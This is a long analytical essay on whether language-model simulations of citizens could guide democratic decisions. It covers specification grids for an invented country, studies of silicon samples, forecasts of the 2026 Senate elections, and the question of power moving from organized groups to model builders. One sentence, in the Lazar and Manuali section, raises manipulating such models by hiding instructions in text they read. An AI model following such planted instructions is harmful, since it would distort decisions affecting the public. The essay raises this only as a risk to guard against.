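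Henry Farrell, in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, speculates that deliberation among citizens chosen by lot appeals both to well-meaning engineers and to people with more self-interested motives. The latter could benefit because whoever runs the process can influence its result without arguing for it in public.

Leike wrote that people should always take part in important decisions, and he did not want simulations to replace democratic institutions. He intended them as a cheap approximation for the many small decisions that nobody could put to a real group. A government that used his method to decide whether to permit a reproductive technology would go against his advice.

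### Coherent extrapolated volition

Leike presented his proposal as a practical step towards coherent extrapolated volition, the goal that Yudkowsky set in 2004 for a very powerful AI. That goal goes much further than briefing people. The AI would have to predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together.

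In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B respects his wishes better than giving him box A. Few people would object, because the man would agree as soon as he looked inside.

The other conditions are harder to defend in this way. If the AI predicts that a religious person would lose their faith after a thousand years of reflection, that person has little reason today to accept the conclusion as their own. Yudkowsky saw the danger of predicting too far ahead, so he wanted the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict or the prediction is uncertain. That protects people from some wrong predictions, but somebody still has to decide how much agreement is enough for the AI to act.

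Leike raised a related difficulty for his own proposal. Making simulated people more capable might improve their decisions, but it would be hard to do this without also changing their values, because real people's values tend to change when they get more education and learn to think more critically. He suggested that in the long run, a much more intelligent AI aligned with each participant could deliberate on that person's behalf.

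Coherent extrapolated volition requires predicting how people's values would develop, whereas Leike wanted to represent the values people have now. Under his proposal, the builder would have to wait for people to change their minds and then record new discussions. He saw slow moral progress as a drawback, but the wait is also a safeguard, because the builder can't attribute a change of values to the public before anyone has gone through it.

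Yudkowsky's answer to who sets the conditions was that the AI should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want it to. But the AI can't determine how people would want it to extrapolate until it has some method of extrapolating, so its designers have to supply the first one. Baum found the same circularity in choosing an electorate. The designers' influence might shrink if many reasonable starting methods led to the same result, but nobody has shown that they would.

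### Lafont's objection to blind deference

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to letting mini-publics decide for everyone else, even if they work perfectly. People trust a mini-public because its members resemble the population. But once the members study the question and change their minds, they no longer think as the population does. If a government follows them against the public's actual opinion, everyone else has to defer blindly to a considered opinion that isn't theirs.

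Lafont argues that citizens can't trust a mini-public's result just because people like them reached it, since such people usually disagree with one another. If a mini-public splits 60 to 40, a citizen who took no part can't know which side they would have joined.

The objection is stronger against an idealized forecast. Members of a mini-public have at least reached their opinion and can explain it to their neighbours. When a model simulates the deliberation, nobody holds the resulting opinion, and citizens would have to trust the model as well as the process.

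The best reply is that deference doesn't have to be blind. Before it decides, a government could present the public with the facts and arguments that changed the simulated answers. If people find them convincing, the decision rests on their own opinion, and if they don't, the forecast was wrong. Lafont accepts mini-publics that contribute to public debate or challenge a decision, so she could accept a forecast used in this way. But the reply works only because people still make the decision, so it doesn't justify replacing a decision with a forecast.

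Lafont's position is harder to defend for Leike's chatbot questions. The public will never debate millions of these questions, and citizens already defer to company employees who deliberate out of sight. An open simulation could improve on that. This argument for simulation is much less persuasive for a national law, because a parliament or a referendum can decide it.

### Two briefings for the invented country

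Suppose the builder of the invented forecast gives every simulated adult a briefing before asking about the reproductive technology. One version focuses on the patients it could help and how doctors would supervise it. The other focuses on unknown long-term effects and the cost. Both are accurate. Each group is again weighted by its share of adults, and the starting point is the original prediction of 49.0 percent.

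| Invented country | Share of adults | No briefing | First briefing | Second briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 60% | 58% (−2) | 54% (−6) |
| Group B | 30% | 40% | 48% (+8) | 38% (−2) |
| Group C | 20% | 35% | 41% (+6) | 36% (+1) |
| Total support | 100% | 49.0% | 51.6% | 45.6% |
| Verdict | | Ban | Permit | Ban |

The first briefing reverses the verdict even though it lowers support in group A, the largest group. Group A's shift takes 1.0 point off the total, but group B's 8-point shift adds 2.4 points and group C's shift adds 1.2.

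The government could check these predictions by giving each briefing to a random sample of real people. But both predictions might be correct. The public would then permit the technology after reading one accurate briefing and ban it after reading the other, and no vote could determine which briefing is right.

Giving everyone both briefings seems fairer. If the two shifts added together, support would be 48.2 percent and the ban would stand. But they may not, since people who have read about the patients may react differently to the risks. The builder would also still have to choose the briefings' order and lengths, and decide whether a religious leader should write a third.

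## Testing whether the modelling choices decide the result

In the invented country, a second data source, a different set of weights or a favourable briefing can each change the predicted verdict from a ban to permission. But changing one choice at a time doesn't show what happens when two or three change together. A builder can test this with a specification grid, also called a multiverse analysis, which is a table showing the verdict for every combination of defensible choices.

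### How to build a specification grid

1. The builder lists the choices behind the forecast, from training data to aggregation rule, and the defensible options for each.
2. The builder runs the forecast with every combination of options.
3. The builder reports the lowest and highest totals, and counts how many combinations lead to each verdict.
4. For each choice, the builder averages the totals under each option. The gap between the highest and lowest average shows how much that choice moves the result.

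Five choices with three options each make 243 combinations, but testing them all doesn't require 243 sets of predictions. The model has to make new predictions only when the data or the briefing changes, because changing the weights or the voting rule just means adding up the same predictions differently.

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, trace the term "multiverse" to a 2016 paper that Gelman co-wrote. He and his colleagues reanalysed a published study of fertility and women's political attitudes, using different data-processing methods that the original researchers had used in other work. Later researchers have run thousands or billions of versions of one analysis. Rohrer and her co-authors still think a multiverse works best as criticism, because it shows which other results somebody could have reported. They are more doubtful about using one to find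 the right answer.

### Eighteen versions of the invented forecast

The invented forecast has two data sources, three sets of weights and three levels of information: no briefing, the briefing about patients, and the briefing about risks and costs. Together they make 18 combinations. The table assumes that a briefing moves each group by the same number of points with either data source, and that more than half of the total is enough to permit the technology.

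| Data on group C (invented) | Briefing | Equal weights | Likely voters | How strongly people are affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (35% support) | None | 49.0% ban | 51.4% permit | 44.0% ban |
| Language model (35% support) | Patients | 51.6% permit | 53.2% permit | 48.2% ban |
| Language model (35% support) | Risks and costs | 45.6% ban | 47.4% ban | 42.0% ban |
| Older survey (45% support) | None | 51.0% permit | 52.6% permit | 48.0% ban |
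| Older survey (45% support) | Patients | 53.6% permit | 54.4% permit | 52.2% permit |
| Older survey (45% support) | Risks and costs | 47.6% ban | 48.6% ban | 46.0% ban |

The totals run from 42.0 to 54.4 percent. Eight combinations permit the technology and ten ban it.

Idealization affects the result most. Average support is 52.2 percent with the patient briefing and 46.2 percent with the risk briefing, a difference of 6.0 points. The averages differ by 4.5 points between the likely-voter weights and the weights for how strongly people are affected, and by 2.4 points between the data sources. Interviews could settle only the choice of data source, which matters least here, but the numbers are invented, so this is not evidence about real forecasts.

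The last column shows why the builder has to run every combination. With those weights, neither the older survey nor the patient briefing alone produces a majority for permitting the technology, but using both produces one of 52.2 percent. A builder who tested each change separately would have reported that the ban held under these weights.

The voting rule can decide the result regardless of the choices about data, weights and briefings. None of the 18 combinations produces a total of three fifths, and none produces a majority in every group, because support in group B never rises above 48 percent. If the government required either a three-fifths majority or a majority in every group, the technology would fail in all 18 combinations.

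### Cummins' 252 silicon samples of the same 85 people

Jamie Cummins built grids from real data in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*. He varied only technical choices and had real answers to compare with, so his grids measure how much a forecast can depend on settings that few readers would think to ask about.

His first study used 85 people from an existing psychology dataset who had answered two sets of questions. One measured belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve. The other asked for their gut feelings about African Americans and European Americans. Cummins simulated these people with nine language models and varied three other choices:

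- **Randomness or effort.** Some models have a "temperature" setting that controls how random their answers are, and he tried four values. Others let the user choose how much they reason before answering, and he tried low and high.
- **Facts about each person.** The model received none, only age and gender, or a long list that included income and political identity.
- **Presentation.** The model saw all the questions at once, one set at a time, or one question at a time.

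The models and their settings made 28 options, and multiplying by three and three again gives 252 silicon samples.

Cummins judged each silicon sample in three ways. The first was whether it ranked people correctly, for example from the weakest to the strongest belief in a just world. The correlation with the real ranking ran from −0.24 to 0.40 for that belief and from −0.29 to 0.22 for gut feelings, so even the best samples ranked people poorly.

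The second was whether the answers had the right spread, using a measure where 0 means two spreads are identical. Two random halves of the real respondents differed by about 0.05 on belief in a just world, while the silicon samples differed from the real respondents by 0.19 on average.

The third was whether the silicon samples reproduced the correlation between the two sets of answers, which was 0.26 among the real people. Their correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate version used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave −0.18 at 1.5 and zero at 0.5.

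Versions of the silicon sample that did well on one criterion often did poorly on another. Those that ranked people better by belief in a just world were, on average, slightly worse at reproducing the relationship between the two scales. The most accurate settings therefore depend on the criterion, and a builder has to decide first what the sample is for.

Cummins checked how much the small sample of 85 people mattered. When he used one random half of the real people to predict the correlation in the other half, the typical error was 0.24, hardly better than the 0.26 for silicon samples, so the human benchmark was unreliable too. But the small sample can't explain why the silicon samples differed so much from each other, since they all simulated the same people. Chance in the models' answers wasn't the main cause either, because the versions with the temperature at zero covered the same range,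 from −0.40 to 0.78.

### A published study rerun in 66 ways

Cummins' second study examined *Out of One, Many*, the paper by Argyle and colleagues that introduced silicon samples. In one of the paper's tests, a model received most of a person's answers from a 2016 election survey and predicted the missing one. The researchers then checked whether the simulated answers were related to each other as the real ones were, for example whether the link between party and church attendance was equally strong. The strengths of these relationships in the simulated and real data correlated at 0.72, a fairly good match.

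Cummins repeated the test on 500 of the respondents with 66 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, prompt style and amount of information. Thirteen combinations didn't produce enough usable answers, in some cases because the model refused to guess a person's race, gender or age. Across the other 53, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. When he left out those three traits, he could use all 66 combinations, and the correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.86.

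Two researchers could honestly report opposite conclusions about whether silicon samples work if one happened to pick a good version and the other a bad one.

Good settings didn't carry over between the studies either. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, with full information about each person, did best in the second study. In the first, it was worse than about three quarters of the versions at reproducing the relationship between the two scales. Cummins' results concern psychological scales and patterns of association rather than majorities, so they don't show how often a predicted decision would flip. But they make it hard to trust a builder who defends a specification by saying it worked elsewhere.

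### The 2026 Senate elections

Comparing forecasts with real answers can narrow a grid by ruling out data sources and models that predict badly. Elections are an especially strict test if the forecast is made before the vote, because the result can't be in the model's data.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes such a test. The researchers created 1,000 simulated voters for each of 14 states with competitive races, drawn from a detailed population table they had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and current party identification. They asked GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, how likely each voter was to choose each candidate. They finalized the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared them with polling averages from the same day.

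| 14 Senate races, November 2026 | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 | 10 |

The typical error here is a root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight.

Verasight sells surveys of people, so it benefits from this result, and it used preliminary returns. The difference is also modest and comes from only fourteen races, whose errors tend to go in the same direction because national events affect them all. Removing each method's average lean leaves errors of about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls, so roughly half of the gap comes from the simulation's stronger lean towards Republicans. However, the polls were a low standard for the simulation to meet.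 Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) found that they understated the Democratic margin by about 4 points on average across 27 races for senator and governor.

Elections can also test a choice of weights. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, looked at 32 cases in which a late poll gave separate figures for registered voters and likely voters. The likely-voter figure was more favourable to Republicans in 25 of them, and in those 25 it missed the result by 4.4 points on average, compared with 2.6 for the registered-voter figure. Morris, who also co-wrote the Verasight report, blames pollsters who judged turnout by whether people had voted before. Those pollsters gave too little weight to people who had skipped the 2024 election but said they would definitely vote in 2026, a group that favoured Democrats by about 50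 points.

Only the election result showed which weights described the 2026 electorate, though Morris notes that relying on past voting usually works. The result couldn't resolve whether a forecast should count only likely voters when no election is planned.

### Hullman's objection to validating on old questions

In *Validating language models as study participants*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues that "validate-then-simulate", which means testing a method on questions with known answers and then trusting it on new ones, doesn't work as a general approach. A good match on the test questions doesn't show that they were absent from the model's training data, or that the model's errors won't distort the quantity a researcher wants to estimate. The researcher needs to know both before replacing human answers with simulated ones.

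In Verasight's earlier work on digital twins, for example, the best system predicted approval of Donald Trump to within about 2 points, which is close to what a repeat poll would achieve. But it was off by 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the American strikes in Venezuela in January 2026. Someone who had validated the system only on presidential approval would have expected a much smaller error on the Venezuela question.

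Her second condition matters even when a forecast gets the total right. Suppose the invented builder's model overstates support by 4 points in group A and understates it by 4 points in groups B and C. With equal weights, the errors cancel, and a comparison with a national survey would show no error. With the weights for how strongly people are affected, the same model understates support by 1.6 points, so checking one cell of the grid doesn't validate the rest.

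Hullman prefers statistical calibration, which uses new human answers to correct the simulated ones. In a simple version, the researcher takes the model's average prediction for the whole population, interviews a random sample, and adds the average difference between what those people said and what the model predicted for them. If the model predicts 49 percent support, and support in the sample is 3 points higher than the model predicted for those people, the corrected estimate is 52 percent. A poor model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

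The drawback is that somebody has to conduct the interviews. According to Hullman, simulated answers have so far added at most about 15 percent to the effective size of a human sample, so a thousand interviews would be worth at most about 1,150. That gain is useful but far too small to replace the survey. Cummins argues that by the time a researcher has collected enough human data to choose good settings, it may be simpler to ask people the question.

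Cummins also chose settings using one half of his human data and tested them on the other. In the election study, the chosen version did nearly as well on the second half, with a correlation of 0.80 compared with 0.88. In the study of 85 people, the chosen version reproduced the relationship between the scales almost perfectly in the first half, but gave a correlation of −0.02 in the second, where the true figure was 0.36. He thinks the small sample is the most likely reason.

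### Would a perfect predictor end the problem?

One could argue that disputes over modelling choices are temporary because models keep improving. Even Verasight, which is sceptical of the method, cut its error on highly partisan questions by about 60 percent between its first attempt and its best system. On this view, if a model could predict everyone's answer correctly, there would be no reason to dispute the choices behind it.

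If a model could give any person's true answer to any question under any conditions, it would settle what group C thinks, how many people in each group would vote, and how each briefing would affect their opinions. These would be large gains, and the builder could no longer pick whichever guess suits the client.

But only one of the three choices in the invented grid would disappear. If true support in group C is 45 percent, nine totals remain, running from 46.0 to 54.4 percent, and the technology is permitted in five of them. If it is 35 percent, the totals run from 42.0 to 53.2 percent and the technology is permitted in three. Even if a perfect model predicted exactly what the public would think after either briefing, the government would still have to decide whether to count the public's view before or after a briefing. It would also have to decide who has standing, how much weight they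 get and whether a bare majority is enough.

The defender could also have the model predict which weights and rules people would choose. This would help if nearly everyone in every group gave the same answer. If they disagree, the builder needs weights and a rule to combine their answers, which is the circularity Baum described.

The objection does succeed for a scheduled referendum, where the law has already made the political choices and only the prediction is left.

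### Close questions

The builder's choices matter most when opinion is nearly balanced. For the invented country, this can be measured by raising or lowering support by the same amount in every group and keeping the rest of the grid unchanged. The original forecast was 49.0 percent. If it had been above 57.0 percent, all 18 combinations would permit the technology, and if it had been 44.6 percent or lower, all 18 would ban it. Between those figures, the verdict depends on which combination is used.

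This range depends on the voting rule. If permitting the technology required three fifths of the total, the modelling choices would affect the result when the original forecast was between about 55 and 67 percent, so the result could be in doubt even with a comfortable majority in favour.

Real grids will be wider or narrower than this, but the comparison is useful for results like those of Heartland Forward. In its simulation, 79.2 percent of the public supported paid leave, and only an unusually large effect of weights or wording would turn that into a minority. Trust in nurses was 52.1 percent, a majority that a small change could reverse. Prediction errors alone could also reverse it if they were as large as Pew's average of 12 points.

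Most specifications agree on lopsided questions, so a builder with strong opinions can do little harm there. But a government has less reason to order a forecast when it already knows the answer, and the questions it pays for are more likely to be close.

### Slanting a grid by leaving things out

A grid looks more trustworthy than a single forecast, so a builder can mislead readers by choosing what goes into it. If the hypothetical builder leaves out the risk briefing, 12 combinations remain and eight of them permit the technology. If the builder leaves out the patient briefing instead, 12 also remain, but only three permit it. In both cases, the builder could truthfully claim to have tested 12 specifications.

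The builder can also change the share of combinations in which permission wins by adding options. If the builder includes a second risk briefing that differs from the first only in wording and has the same effect, the grid grows to 24 combinations and that share falls from nearly half to a third, although no opinion has changed.

These counts show which verdicts a defensible forecast could have produced, but only if every specification is defensible. Eight out of 18 doesn't mean a 44 percent chance that permission is right, because nobody has shown that the 18 specifications are equally good or independent of each other. Reading the counts as odds is a mistake that Rohrer and colleagues describe as an "illusion of probability", a term from earlier research on how people present multiverses.

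The default can distort the count even more. Including all three voting rules makes 54 combinations. If the technology is illegal now and the proposal is to permit it, it becomes legal in eight of them. If it is legal now and the proposal is to ban it, the same predicted opinions keep it legal in 44, and the ban fails every time under the two stricter rules.

Even researchers with no client to please disagree about which analyses to include. Rohrer and colleagues recall a team that ran a large grid of analyses on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology, and concluded that any link was small. Critics ran their own grid on the same data, looked specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative link. The two groups disagreed partly about which question to ask.

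Verdict forecasts have the same problem, because some options in a grid are different ways to estimate the same quantity, while others change the quantity being estimated. Both data sources give estimates of what group C thinks now. Equal weights and likely-voter weights give estimates for different publics, and adding a briefing changes the estimate from what people think to what they would think if briefed. The average of all 18 invented totals is 49.2 percent, but it isn't an estimate of anybody's opinion because it combines these different quantities.

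It is better to let readers find the cells that match their own views. Someone who believes that all adults should count equally, and that the government should act on what they think today, without a briefing, needs only two of the 18 cells, 49.0 and 51.0 percent. For that reader, the verdict depends entirely on group C, and a survey could settle it. Someone who also wants to use opinions formed without a briefing, but prefers to weight people by how strongly the decision affects them, gets a ban with either data source and doesn't need to know which is right.

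This works only for views the builder thought to include. The invented grid has no column for a reader who wants 16-year-olds to count. Fixing the list of options before anyone sees the results would stop the builder from dropping inconvenient ones later, but it wouldn't add that column.

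## Whether power moves from organized groups to model builders

In the invented country, whoever picks the model's specification can get either verdict on the reproductive technology without changing anyone's mind. Organizations such as patients' associations, churches and fertility clinics would normally compete to influence a law on this technology. If the government follows a forecast, some of these organizations' power may pass to the people who build the model.

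The argument goes like this:

1. Organized groups influence governments by mobilizing supporters, supplying information and bargaining.
2. A verdict forecast counts everyone's predicted views, whether or not they belong to a group, so a government that uses one needs the groups less.
3. On a close question, the forecast's verdict depends on the specification.
4. Whoever chooses the specification therefore gains influence that the groups lose.

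The grid of 18 invented forecasts supports the claim about close questions. The rest of the argument depends on how politics works, which people have disagreed about since opinion polls were new.

### How much influence groups have now

In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested who influences US federal policy. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that national surveys had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with a median income and among people at the 90th income percentile, who stood in for the economic elite. They also recorded the positions of powerful interest groups and combined them into one score:

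net group support = ln(*F* + 1) − ln(*O* + 1)

*F* is the number of groups strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and *O* is the same sum for the opponents. Because of the logarithms, each further group on one side adds less to the score than the one before. If no group is opposed, a second strong supporter raises the score by 0.41 and an eleventh raises it by 0.09.

The table gives the estimated chance that the government adopts a proposal when one set of people changes its position and the other two stay neutral.

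| Whose position changes | Chance of adoption if they mostly oppose it | Chance of adoption if they mostly favour it |
|---|---|---|
| People with a median income | About 30% | About 30% |
| People at the 90th income percentile | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

Interest groups therefore seem to matter a lot, and the average citizen's opinions hardly at all. The groups also represented the public poorly. Across the proposals, the correlation between their positions and the average citizen's was 0.04. The correlation was 0.12 for groups with a mass membership, such as labour unions, and −0.10 for business groups.

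Gilens and Page have since called some of their critics' objections sensible, and their own figures are also a reason for caution. All three measures together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in whether proposals passed. People with median and high incomes often wanted the same policies, so their effects are hard to separate, and ordinary people often got what they wanted anyway. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000, which is comfortable but hardly elite.

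A bigger limitation for the argument about forecasts is that the study can't show why groups succeed. Groups may give officials information, fund their campaigns, threaten them with angry voters, or back proposals that were going to pass anyway. Of these, a forecast could replace only some of the information.

The study also suggests that forecasts might change less than people expect. A national survey had asked about all 1,779 proposals, so officials could have known what the average citizen wanted. The study estimates that the average citizen's preference made almost no difference to what the government did. Even when 80 percent of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43 percent of the time. This evidence is weaker if the critics are right that ordinary people have more influence than the study found. But it suggests that the lack of a good measure of public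 opinion isn't the only reason officials follow groups. To take much power from groups, a forecast would also need some authority over the decision.

### The same dispute over opinion polls

George Gallup and Saul Rae defended the new opinion polls in *The Pulse of Democracy* (1940). Verba (1996) writes in *The Citizen as Respondent* that the pioneers of polling expected it to replace speculation with science and make democracy more responsive. Gallup liked to point out that the public was often ahead of Congress. Time's *The Black & White Beans* reported that, by Gallup's own figures, the public had been three months ahead on the military draft in 1940 and nine months ahead on repealing the neutrality embargo.

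A legislator with such figures doesn't have to take a lobbyist's word for what the country wants. The American Historical Association's *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946) judged that polls were probably as important as pressure groups and newspapers. On this optimistic view, verdict forecasts should weaken groups that falsely claim to speak for a majority, and could do so on thousands of questions that no pollster has asked. Gallup called a poll a "sampling referendum", but Verba notes that even Gallup did not think of polls as a way to make laws.

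Early attitudes to polling also depended on who benefited from the results. Gallup correctly predicted Franklin Roosevelt's landslide in 1936. In 1940, according to The Nation, most criticism of polls came from conservative opponents of Roosevelt's New Deal, who complained that polls merely added up popular ignorance. A group that dislikes a forecast will probably find fault with the method, and it may well be right.

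### Verba on people who cannot make themselves heard

Verba made the strongest case for counting people who don't organize. He argued that officials can't give equal consideration to people they know nothing about, so citizens have to tell officials what they need. But writing a persuasive letter or running a meeting takes skills that some people practice much more than others. In his research with Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady, about 90 percent of people with an advanced education and a professional job said they planned meetings and gave presentations, compared with about 5 percent of people with a high school education and a lower-status job.

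Verba compared Americans who received Social Security, which mainly pays pensions, with those on AFDC, then the main cash benefit for poor families with children. People on AFDC were more than twice as likely to have had serious trouble meeting basic needs in the past year. But three times as many Social Security recipients had been politically active about their programme, and they were eight times as likely to belong to an organization concerned with it. An official who listened only to the people who got in touch would hear more from Social Security recipients, even though people on AFDC were more likely to need help.

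A survey reaches people who would never write to a politician, and taking part requires no money or political skill. It can also reveal when a group's leaders don't speak for the people they claim to represent. Verba's examples include polls in which gun owners disagreed with the National Rifle Association (NRA) and others in which half of Cuban Americans rejected a leading Cuban American organization's position on isolating Cuba. The gun owner polls didn't defeat the NRA, but its opponents could use them against it.

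Verdict forecasts would increase equality under Verba's argument, but only if the predictions are good. His surveys worked because poor people know better than anyone whether they struggled to pay for food last year. A model has to infer their answers, and Pew's digital twins were less accurate for people with little education. A forecast can give a welfare recipient the same weight as a lawyer and still get the recipient's opinion wrong, and the government would then believe it had consulted people when it had only seen wrong predictions of their views.

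Verba also thought that counting everyone equally could be unfair to people who care intensely. In his data, twice as many Americans held the most pro-choice position on abortion as held the most pro-life one. But abortion accounted for 58 percent of the pro-life group's political activity and only 11 percent of the pro-choice group's. If people in both groups had been equally active overall, the pro-life group would have produced about 2.6 times as much activity on abortion (58 divided by twice 11). The actual gap was smaller because people in the pro-choice group were more active overall.

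Verba believed strongly held preferences should count for more, so he thought it appropriate for officials to give the pro-life side more attention than its numbers alone would justify. He wanted polls only to moderate that advantage, whereas a forecast that counts each adult once would remove it. The builder could restore some of it by having the model also predict how strongly people feel, but Pew's twins did this badly on abortion.

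### Blumer on opinion that works through groups

The sociologist Herbert Blumer, in *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling* (1948), thought pollsters were measuring the wrong thing. He described society as a network of groups with unequal power, including companies, unions and farmers' organizations. In his view, opinion forms as these groups argue with one another, and it affects policy only when it reaches a decision-maker, who judges which views have enough backing to count.

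Blumer argued that a legislator who learns from a poll what percentage of people oppose a bill still needs to know who these people are, how well organized they are, whether they will still care next year and whether they are going to cause trouble. A poll gives the same weight to the opinions of an archbishop and an itinerant labourer, and he argued that this remains true even if every answer is accurate.

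Blumer accepted that polls predict elections well, because every vote counts the same, and he accepted this for buying toothpaste and going to the cinema too. But he thought it was a mistake to infer that polls also capture opinion on issues that nobody is voting on, where people don't have equal influence.

If Blumer is right, organized groups would lose little power to a verdict forecast. The forecast might show that 51 percent of the invented country would permit the technology, and a government might still ban it because doctors threatened to resign. Parties would take a forecast of an actual election seriously, however, because votes decide whether they stay in office.

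One could object that Blumer described unequal influence without justifying it. He anticipated this objection and answered that anyone who wants equally weighted opinions to guide policy is proposing a reform rather than defending polls as a way to study society. That seems correct, but it doesn't settle whether the reform is a good idea. Blumer doubted its value because much of the population would be indifferent to any given issue. In a footnote, he allowed that a "referendum" of this kind might be useful as a "corrective supplement" to the usual process. A government that used a forecast only to check lobbyists' claims about public opinion would stay within that limit.

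### Ginsberg on polls and the state

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *History of mass public opinion and the political process*, the political scientist Benjamin Ginsberg accepted in *The Captive Public: How Mass Opinion Promotes State Power* (1986) that polls and elections had made governments more responsive. But he worried that governments can easily manipulate the mass opinion that should restrain them.

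Polls can weaken groups in a related way, by making their leaders less useful to the government. Suppose a union leader tells ministers that the members will never accept a pay freeze. This is a strong bargaining position as long as only the union knows what its members think. A government with its own poll can find out whether the leader is bluffing, and may address the members directly. A verdict forecast would let the government check the leader's claim without the members knowing.

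If this argument is right, power moves to the state rather than to the model builder. A government could test dozens of messages on a simulated public, find the one that produces a majority, and use it on the real public. But a union can still call a strike, and if the forecast was wrong, the government will find out when the members walk out.

### What groups do besides reporting opinions

Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that people work out what they want by belonging to parties, churches, unions and movements, and by dealing with other groups that want something else. Members of a group therefore don't start with fixed opinions that a model could simply extract. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell complains that many people who write about AI and democracy would like to remove the politics. Their usual example is a mini-public that discusses an issue politely, as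 if nobody in the room had power over anyone else. Farrell thinks democracy is at its best when it keeps struggles over power peaceful and reasonably fair.

One of Farrell and Han's examples is ISAIAH, an organization in Minnesota whose members include churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and rural groups. When the US Supreme Court overturned the right to abortion in 2022, many of ISAIAH's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition and some of its rural members supported the decision. The leaders, who had met every month for years, negotiated a way to stay together. In 2023, they helped pass a large package of social legislation in a state senate where their allies had a majority of one.

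A forecast of ISAIAH's members in 2022 might have correctly predicted that they were split on abortion. It would have been much harder to predict that people on both sides would keep working together for childcare and other benefits, because they had to reach that agreement themselves. A government with only the forecast would not have had that compromise.

This example doesn't prove that groups usually work this well. Farrell and Han say that ISAIAH is not typical, and that strong civic associations helped the Nazis rise to power in Germany. Their argument is also less persuasive for people who have no group to negotiate for them. For example, a patient too ill to attend meetings gets nothing from a compromise between organizations that ignored patients.

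Groups also supply facts. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, point out that political opponents have an incentive to find information that would otherwise stay hidden. In the invented country, a patients' association might know that a common side effect is missing from the official figures. A simulation of patients would include this fact only if someone had already written it down in a source available to the model or its builder.

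Another advantage of organized groups is that members have some control over their leaders, because they can vote them out, stop paying subscriptions or leave. Someone whose simulated counterpart gives the wrong answer can do none of these things. But members' control is often weak. Blumer noted that many members may be indifferent to their organization's position, or may disagree with it without rebelling, and the gap between gun owners' views and the NRA's suggests the same. People outside the group have no control over what it does in their name.

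### Predicted preferences in an unequal society

The philosophers Lazar and Manuali want language models kept out of formal decisions, but they take the case for simulated voters seriously and think experiments with them are worth running. Politicians often represent voters badly, and an AI agent that learned one citizen's preferences might represent that person more faithfully. People with little free time could then have a say on many more laws than they do now.

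Elections settle conflicts among people with unequal resources and opposing interests, so the losers need a reason to accept the result. After a majority vote, they can see how the count went and try again at the next election. When a language model produces the result, the losers have a harder time checking whether anyone tampered with it or whether the model was biased against them. Lazar and Manuali add that high stakes would give people a strong incentive to manipulate the model, for example by hiding instructions in the text it reads.

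A defender of verdict forecasts can partly answer this by pointing out that a builder can publish the weights, the aggregation rule and the predictions for each group, so anyone can check the arithmetic. But correct arithmetic doesn't show that the predictions are accurate. If someone in group C doubts that 35 percent of the group supports the technology, the builder can't point to the people who said so. The losing side in a human survey also has to trust a sample, but another pollster could interview the same group and would at least be measuring its real members.

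Lazar and Manuali also object that these systems treat people's preferences as fixed. Methods that let a simulated person reconsider would help, but they can't give citizens the experience Lazar and Manuali value, of changing their minds because they listened to someone they disagree with.

This objection also applies to ordinary polls, and few people think polls should stop because of it. It becomes serious when a forecast replaces a debate or a vote. Inequality makes the problem worse. If poor people have never had the chance to organize, a forecast may correctly show that they expect little from the government. Counting their views equally would still produce a verdict that reflects their lack of power. They might ask for more if they could organize first.

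### Who uses simulated publics now

There is little public evidence about political users. One clear case is the maternal health study by Heartland Forward, an organized advocate, so at least one group has already adopted the technology that supposedly threatens groups. In Britain, the reported experiments with synthetic voters in Downing Street still fall short of a government following a forecast.

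Parties could also use simulated focus groups, in which AI personas discuss a message or a policy as a small group of voters would. Campaigns rarely publish their internal research, so it is hard to know how many do this. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team wrote guidelines for parties considering simulated focus groups.

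Novelli's guidelines start with why a party wants to simulate voters. If it wants to understand how voters make sense of politics, he thinks it should not use simulations, because they miss things like silence and embarrassment. If it wants help with a decision, whether to use them depends on the risk and on how closely the simulated voters resemble real people. Simulated voters may be fine for brainstorming, but a party should not rely on them to decide whether to join an alliance.

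Novelli prefers a simulated population that matches the statistics of a real one without copying anyone in particular. He doesn't recommend simply asking a chatbot to invent a voter, because chatbots simulate average behaviour well but outliers badly, and in politics an outlier may change everyone else's mind. Digital twins might be more accurate, but they raise legal problems and need more computing power.

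These guidelines sensibly keep the technology away from the decisions where mistakes would do the most damage. But they work only if parties follow them, and a party in a hurry may be tempted to treat an irreversible decision as brainstorming.

Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, raised a different concern with Karpas. If politicians learn what the public thinks from AI and then repeat it to the public, people's idea of their own society will come partly from the simulation. She also said human focus groups have never captured public opinion perfectly. But real participants can at least tell a party it has misunderstood them.

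### When power would go to the model builder

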